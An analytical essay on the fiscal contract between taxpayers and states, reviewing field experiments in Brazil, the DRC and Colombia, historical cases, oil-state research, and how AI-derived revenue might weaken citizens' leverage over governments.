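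The Brazilian evidence covers whole municipalities, so it cannot show which residents stopped paying. Corrupt officials may also be worse at collecting taxes, or may excuse their friends from paying. Garfias later co-wrote the Mexico City study, which uses individual tax records and finds no change in payment when services improve. Both results could be right if people are more likely to withhold taxes over corruption than to pay more for better services.

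### Tax collectors at the door in Kananga

The other half of the bargain is that people demand more from a state that taxes them. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) tested this in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where few residents had ever paid a formal tax. The provincial government randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods to send property tax collectors to. The campaign raised tax compliance by about 11 percentage points and political participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent.

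Weigel measured participation by whether people attended a public meeting with the government or submitted an evaluation of its performance. Both took time and money, so they are better evidence of a demand than survey answers are. The tax collector's visit may have mattered as much as the payment, though, because most people in the taxed neighbourhoods still paid nothing, and a collector at the door shows residents that the state exists and may have money to spend.

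A later campaign in Kananga tested whether it matters who collects the tax. State agents collected it in some neighbourhoods, and in others the government used city chiefs, local notables who settle disputes and organise repairs. 78 per cent of people had some or a lot of trust in the chiefs, against 40 per cent for state tax collectors. If residents came to see the tax as the chief's responsibility, they might stop holding the government to account for it.

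Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability*, studied 101 of these neighbourhoods. They gave 2,631 households forms to request a public audit of a cash programme for the poor that the government and the chiefs ran together. Residents who wanted an audit had to take the form to a locked box in the city centre, and transport there cost about a day's wage.

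About 17 per cent of households asked for an audit of the government, and nearly the same share asked for an audit of the chief. Compliance was 3.5 percentage points higher where chiefs collected the tax, but demand for audits of the government was only 1.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most residents knew that the money went to the state. Addressing them on the form as "taxpayers" rather than "citizens" also made no difference.

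The chiefs study does not confirm that taxation creates demands, because collectors taxed nearly all the neighbourhoods in it. Its estimate is also too imprecise to show that using chiefs is harmless. The 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall of 7 points in requests for audits of the government, which is larger than the increase Weigel found. Ahrenshop and colleagues also measured demand about a year after the tax campaign, and people may have stopped thinking about the tax by then.

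Residents who demand an audit won't necessarily get a clinic. For the contract to work, the government must expect to lose revenue if it ignores their demands. These experiments measured what residents asked for, and a weak government might find it cheaper to refuse and send the collectors back.

### Taxes hidden in prices

We can learn little from the experiments about taxes on goods and services, which matter most for Timmons's claim about the poor. Shoppers can withhold those taxes only by buying from sellers who don't charge them, and those sellers are cheaper whether the local clinic is open or shut. For such purchases to put pressure on the government, families would have to return to taxed shops when services improved. Returning might cost a family that spends 200 a month another 20, and the government wouldn't notice that one family had switched. Property owners can also free-ride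 on what others pay, but the tax office knows who they are.

The shopkeeper has more leverage because he decides whether to register and how much of his sales to declare. He may want street lighting and protection from theft more than he wants vaccinations. If the state bargains with shopkeepers, poor customers could bear much of the tax while the shopkeepers decide what it buys. Timmons's theory works only if the people who bear the tax are the same people who can withhold it, or if the two groups at least want the same things.

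People may also demand less from the state when taxes are hidden. Collectors in Kananga went door to door, so residents almost certainly knew the state was asking them for tax. But a shopper may not know how much tax she pays, or that she pays any.

Poor people can also put pressure on governments by voting. In Acayucan the mayor could not stand for immediate re-election, but one political family governed the city for three terms in a row. That family probably cared more about reducing residents' dissatisfaction than about collecting an extra dollar of tax per property, so it would have had a reason to pave streets no matter who paid for them.

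### From taxation to representation

A government can provide services without giving people any say in how it rules, so evidence that taxation brings services is not evidence that it brings representation. Michael Ross, in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), tested two versions of the claim about representation with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. The first is that people demand representation when taxes are high, and the second is that they demand it when taxes are high relative to the services they get. Ross found support only for the second.

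This finding fits poorly with the idea that services and representation come from the same bargain. If two rulers each take a fifth of national income, and one spends it on roads and clinics while the other keeps half, the second is more likely, on Ross's evidence, to face pressure for democracy. A ruler who honors the fiscal contract may therefore be able to put off elections, because taxpayers who get what they paid for have less to complain about.

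Timmons (2010), in *Taxation and Representation in Recent History*, examined how democracy affects taxes. Across about 100 countries between 1970 and 1999, he found that becoming more democratic tended to raise taxes on consumption but not on income. New voters therefore seem to help pay for what they want. This fits the contract view better than the view that democracy lets the poor make the rich pay, under which one would expect income taxes to rise.

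The two findings are compatible. High taxes with little in return could help bring about democracy, and democracy could then make people more willing to pay taxes on consumption. But those taxes could have risen for other reasons. In the same period, international organisations were advising many poorer countries to adopt value added tax, which is easier to collect than income tax where few people have formal jobs.

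In *Representation and Taxation in the American South 1820–1910*, Jensen, Pardelli and Timmons (2023) studied states whose main revenue came from property taxes that fell mostly on a small landowning elite. These elites sometimes taxed themselves quite heavily, even though landowners have a reputation for resisting taxes, since they cannot move their land out of reach. How heavily they taxed themselves depended on their economic interests and on how over-represented they were in state government.

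Simple capture theory does not predict this, because the group in control was paying the taxes. The elites could accept higher taxes with less fear that someone else would decide how to spend the money. This resembles Levi's argument that people pay more readily when they can trust promises about spending, but here the taxpayers largely controlled the government. Most Black Southerners were enslaved for the first half of the period, and white governments repressed them politically for much of the rest. A state can therefore have a working exchange with its taxpayers while exploiting most of the people who produce its wealth.

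### Parliament as a duty

England is the usual example of a ruler giving people representation in exchange for taxes, but *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis 2015) argues that English kings could already tax and command their most powerful subjects before Parliament existed. The kings held ultimate rights over land, and nobles who held land from them owed payments and attendance at court in return. From the eleventh century, failing to appear at court marked a noble as a rebel.

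Towns and counties had little choice either. The king ordered them to send representatives with full power to bind their communities, so that nobody at home could later reject what Parliament had agreed. The communities also bore the cost, which for a knight could be twice the daily wage for military service. In the thirteenth century these representatives mostly assented to what the king and the nobles had already settled.

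On this account, heavy taxation created the demand for limits on the king. King John extracted huge sums from his nobles, and in 1215 they forced him to accept Magna Carta, which regulated what he could demand of them. Nobles who paid tax had a reason to keep attending the assembly that set it. Where rulers in continental Europe could not tax nobles, the nobles had less reason to defend such assemblies. Those rulers bargained with towns instead, and later suppressed many of the resulting institutions.

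Boucoyannis disputes Bates and Lien's expectation that the owners of movable wealth win influence. She argues that in a poor farming economy landowners had more wealth than merchants and more power to resist a king, even though they could not take their land elsewhere. Her argument concerns how representation began. She accepts that bargaining could win further rights once a parliament was established, which leaves room for a fiscal contract later.

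In England, as in Kananga, the state began collecting taxes before residents made their demands. But medieval English taxpayers got little in exchange. The king spent most of the money on his own purposes, including distant wars to defend his family's lands, and local communities paid for their own public goods.

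## What happens when the state's money does not come from its citizens

A government funded by oil, foreign aid or grants from a higher level of government needs to collect much less money from its people. Timmons expected such governments to "spend wantonly", and pointed to the many resource-rich countries with low human development and insecure property rights. Political scientists call a state funded mainly by income from a resource a rentier state.

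Badly governed oil states are weak evidence that money from sources other than citizens makes government worse, because their governments might have been just as bad without oil. Better evidence comes from comparing what similar governments do with an extra unit of tax revenue and an extra unit of other revenue.

### Taxes and grants in Brazil

Brazil's municipalities run primary schools, and they can spend their own taxes and their main federal grant as they like. Gadenne (2017), in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, compared how they spent extra money from each source. The extra tax revenue came from a programme that lent towns money to improve their tax offices. Towns decided when to apply, but the lender's constraints determined when they could start, which helps separate the programme's effect from the effect of mayors' enthusiasm for it. The extra grants came from a federal formula under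 which payments jump when a town's population crosses one of 14 thresholds.

Gadenne's 2016 working paper estimates that the programme raised tax revenue by 10 to 11 reais per head, or about 10 per cent. An extra 10 reais of tax led to 4 to 5 per cent more classrooms per child and better-equipped schools. Crossing a population threshold raised grants by a similar amount, 12 to 14 reais, but had no detectable effect on the number of classrooms or the quality of schools.

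Towns spent the grants. Total spending rose by about as much as revenue, whether the extra money came from grants or taxes. There are no data on most of the other things they might have bought. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues found that the same grants increased corruption in smaller towns, whereas Gadenne found no sign that the extra taxes did.

By a rough calculation, about half of the extra tax went to schools. Towns spent 28 per cent of their 450 reais of revenue per head on education and had 9.2 classrooms for every 1,000 school-age children, so each classroom per 1,000 children cost 0.28 × 450 / 9.2 = 13.7 reais per head. At that price, the 0.32 to 0.45 extra classrooms cost between 4 and 6 reais per head.

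Towns volunteered for the tax programme, so the effects of taxes and grants are not perfectly comparable. In the small group of towns that joined the programme and were also subject to the thresholds, extra grants again did not improve schools. But in some of the smaller samples, the difference between taxes and grants could be due to chance.

Two other findings limit the conclusion. Neither kind of money increased the number of municipal health units, although Timmons's theory is mainly about health. Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison also found that the same federal grants improved schooling and literacy in the 1980s, when towns had much less revenue and the grant increases were far larger relative to the local economy. Outside money can evidently pay for services where a government starts with very little revenue.

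### Oil royalties in Colombia

In Colombia, the law reserves oil royalties for education, health and water until towns meet certain targets, while towns can spend most of their property tax as they choose, so royalties should do more for those services. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, tested this with data from 2005 to 2011. Property tax revenue rises when a national agency reassesses a town's land and buildings, which it does largely on its own schedule. Royalties follow the world price of oil, which Colombia produces too little to influence.

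An extra 10,000 pesos of property tax per head raised school enrolment by 1.4 per cent and an index of water quality by 14 per cent, but had no detectable effect on infant mortality. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect on any of these services.

When the oil price peaked in 2008, the average oil town received 100,000 pesos per head more than in 2005, equal to a fifth of the average town's annual revenue. Diminishing returns can hardly explain why services failed to improve at all, though oil towns may have struggled to spend so much money well. The towns themselves don't seem to explain the difference either, because reassessments improved services in oil towns too.

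Royalties made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor, find him guilty and remove him from office. In the published version, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2025), higher tax revenue made prosecution less likely.

These results support Timmons's expectation about outside money better than they support his explanation. In his model, a ruler provides services so that people keep paying taxes in later years. A Colombian mayor serves four years and cannot stand for re-election, so later tax revenue should matter little to him. The property owners didn't bargain either, since the agency simply raised their valuations.

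Residents may watch money more closely when they paid it in taxes. Martínez found that protests about public services became more likely when taxes rose and less likely when royalties rose, though the difference could be due to chance. In Brazil, the gap between the effects of taxes and grants was smaller in towns with a local radio station, which could inform residents about the public budget. If information is the reason, publicising oil money could have some of the same effect as taxing people.

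Outside money may also change how much tax a government collects. Castaneda found that after Colombia changed its royalty law, municipalities that gained royalties collected less tax. Those that lost royalties collected more, but not enough to make up for the loss.

### Oil and democracy

Research comparing countries has concentrated on whether oil harms democracy. Many studies had found less democracy in countries with more oil, but these countries also differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

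In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that the effect of oil had changed. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

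The timing supports a fiscal explanation, because the difference appeared only once governments received most of the money. However, six of the eleven long-standing producers that Andersen and Ross list are on the Persian Gulf, and that region may have had other reasons for staying authoritarian. Their statistical models control for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, but not for changes specific to one region.

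Authoritarian oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. People who pay little tax may therefore still have some leverage over their rulers.

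Norway shows that strong institutions can survive the arrival of oil. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had a capable civil service, little corruption and an active press. Its public oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so its experience doesn't show what would happen to good institutions if a government stopped needing taxpayers.

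### Outside money in the 60-and-90 example

In the earlier example, the state nets 60 from a group without providing services. If it provides services that cost 20, it collects 90 and keeps 70. Adding 200 from oil raises these totals to 260 and 270. Services still bring in 10 more than they cost, so a ruler who wants as much money as possible still provides them.

Oil could end the bargain by making the extra tax revenue seem not worth the effort. Suppose a ruler will run clinics only if they raise his income by at least a tenth. If they raise it from 60 to 70, the increase is 17 per cent, and he runs them. If he also receives 200 from oil, they raise his income from 260 to 270, an increase of only 4 per cent, and he does not.

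The state can also spend oil money on police. If they enable it to net more than 70 by collecting taxes through force alone, the group loses its services. A ruler would already have hired such police if they raised enough revenue to cover their cost and he could afford them. Oil therefore matters most when he could not otherwise have paid to train and equip them, or when he wants them anyway to guard the oil fields.

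The bargain also ends if people no longer have enough income to tax. If taxable income falls by 80 per cent, the state collects 12 without services and 18 with them. The services now add only 6 to revenue, so the state will not provide them unless they cost less than 6.

| Situation | Net revenue without services | Net revenue with services | Does the state provide them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside money | 60 | 90 − 20 = 70 | Yes |
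| 200 of oil money | 260 | 290 − 20 = 270 | Yes |
| 200 of outside money, taxable income down 80 per cent | 212 | 218 − 20 = 198 | No |
| The same, but services cost 4 | 212 | 218 − 4 = 214 | Yes |

### States that live on AI profits

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial intelligence could make states much less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, they will also generate much of the tax revenue, and the state will have less reason to invest in people's skills. It will also need fewer human soldiers, police officers and officials, who can currently refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as existing examples of governments that depend less on their people. They accept that public services might improve at first, but argue that the state would have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties.

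AI could bring the state outside money, make force cheaper and shrink the tax base all at once. That would be worse for citizens than an oil discovery, which usually leaves most of them able to earn a living.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a similar argument in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, but they exaggerate what happens in rentier states. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths in Oman.

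Governments in rich countries are still far from relying on AI profits for revenue. Corporate taxes of all kinds supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood describe labour income as the main source of tax revenue in advanced economies and consumption taxes as a secondary source.

Timmons found that countries raising more revenue from capital tended to have more secure property but not better public health. If AI companies came to fund the state, it might therefore protect their data centres and enforce their contracts while neglecting clinics. But when Timmons compared each OECD country with itself over time, taxes on capital predicted social spending nearly as well as taxes on goods did. Rich democracies might therefore still spend AI revenue on their citizens.

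By Bates and Lien's reasoning, AI owners would gain more influence over policy if they could move their wealth abroad. A finished data centre is very hard to move, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere. Profits are easier to move, because multinational companies can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Governments would be better able to tax what economists call rents, meaning returns above what an owner needs to make an investment worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood cite land, rights to radio spectrum and unique datasets as examples.

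### Taxing money that the state handed out

If labour income shrinks, Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue. Irwin and colleagues restate their result for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable labour responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 per cent of GDP when α is 0.4 to less than 10 per cent when α is 0.9.

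Timmons found better public health where states raised more from taxes on goods and services, but whether a shift to consumption taxes would preserve the fiscal contract depends on where shoppers get their money. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on labour income plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. A family with no wages or savings therefore contributes nothing of its own when it pays the tax.

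Suppose a family's only income is 1,200 a month from the state, which charges a 20 per cent sales tax. The family buys goods worth 1,000 and pays 200 in tax. If it finds shops that don't charge the tax, the government loses 200, but it can recover the loss by cutting the payment to 1,000. The family has little leverage over the government because the government can stop its income altogether.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about redistribution in general. People who live on state payments lose their economic influence over the government, and the government gains economic influence over them. Consumption taxes preserve this influence only for people who still have wages or wealth of their own.

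Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies often charge. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold to final consumers, and cloud providers would check the count. The tax would raise money in the countries where people use AI, even if the companies are based elsewhere. But reliable collection would make it hard for users to withhold the tax, so the government would have little need to offer them services in return.

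Consumption taxes could fail too if AI systems come to use a growing share of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing AI capital directly at that stage. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at around 4 per cent.

### Leverage without taxes

Citizens who pay no tax can still vote, and a government that has to win elections needs their support wherever its money comes from. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while AI systems draft the laws and advise politicians, and that AI-powered security forces could stop protests before they put pressure on the government. This would require much more than a change in the source of revenue, because governments would also have to hand over many decisions to AI systems and be able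 to suppress opposition without much human help.

Existing institutions may also limit the harm from oil revenue. Andersen and Ross think the most credible version of the oil curse is that authoritarian states with a lot of oil revenue are less likely to become democratic, which does not imply that established democracies collapse when they find oil. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively high levels of democracy did not.

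Another proposal is for the public to own part of the AI economy. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to be to fund universal payments totalling 11 per cent of American GDP. On the tasks that machines can do, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as existing automation if the government captured about 15 per cent of the income from AI capital, or 3.2 times as productive if it captured a third. Nayebi cites Singapore and Abu Dhabi as models for capturing income through public investments as well as taxes.

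A state investment fund would make the payments easier to afford, but its returns, like oil royalties, are non-tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood also list "Universal Basic Capital", under which ordinary people would own shares in AI companies. This would do more to preserve a fiscal contract, because the government would have to tax its citizens' dividends. It would work only if the government could not easily take the shares back.

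AI could also make public services cheap enough to be worth providing even to people who pay little tax, but *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model of the European Union, automation raises wages, which makes public services more expensive relative to other goods because they rely heavily on human labour. In the main scenario, the economy grows by 12 per cent, yet if public services keep up with demand, the budget deficit still rises by nearly 1 per cent of value added, mostly because income shifts from workers to capital, which governments tax more lightly.

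Everyone stays employed in that model, however, so it describes a milder change than an 80 per cent fall in taxable income. If all wages fell by 80 per cent, including those of nurses and teachers, a service that cost 20, all of it wages, would cost 4, and the state in the example would again gain by providing it. The state would gain only if wages made up more than seven-eighths of the original cost. If incomes fell because most people lost their jobs while nurses kept their pay, the service would still cost 20 unless machines could do much of the nurses' work.
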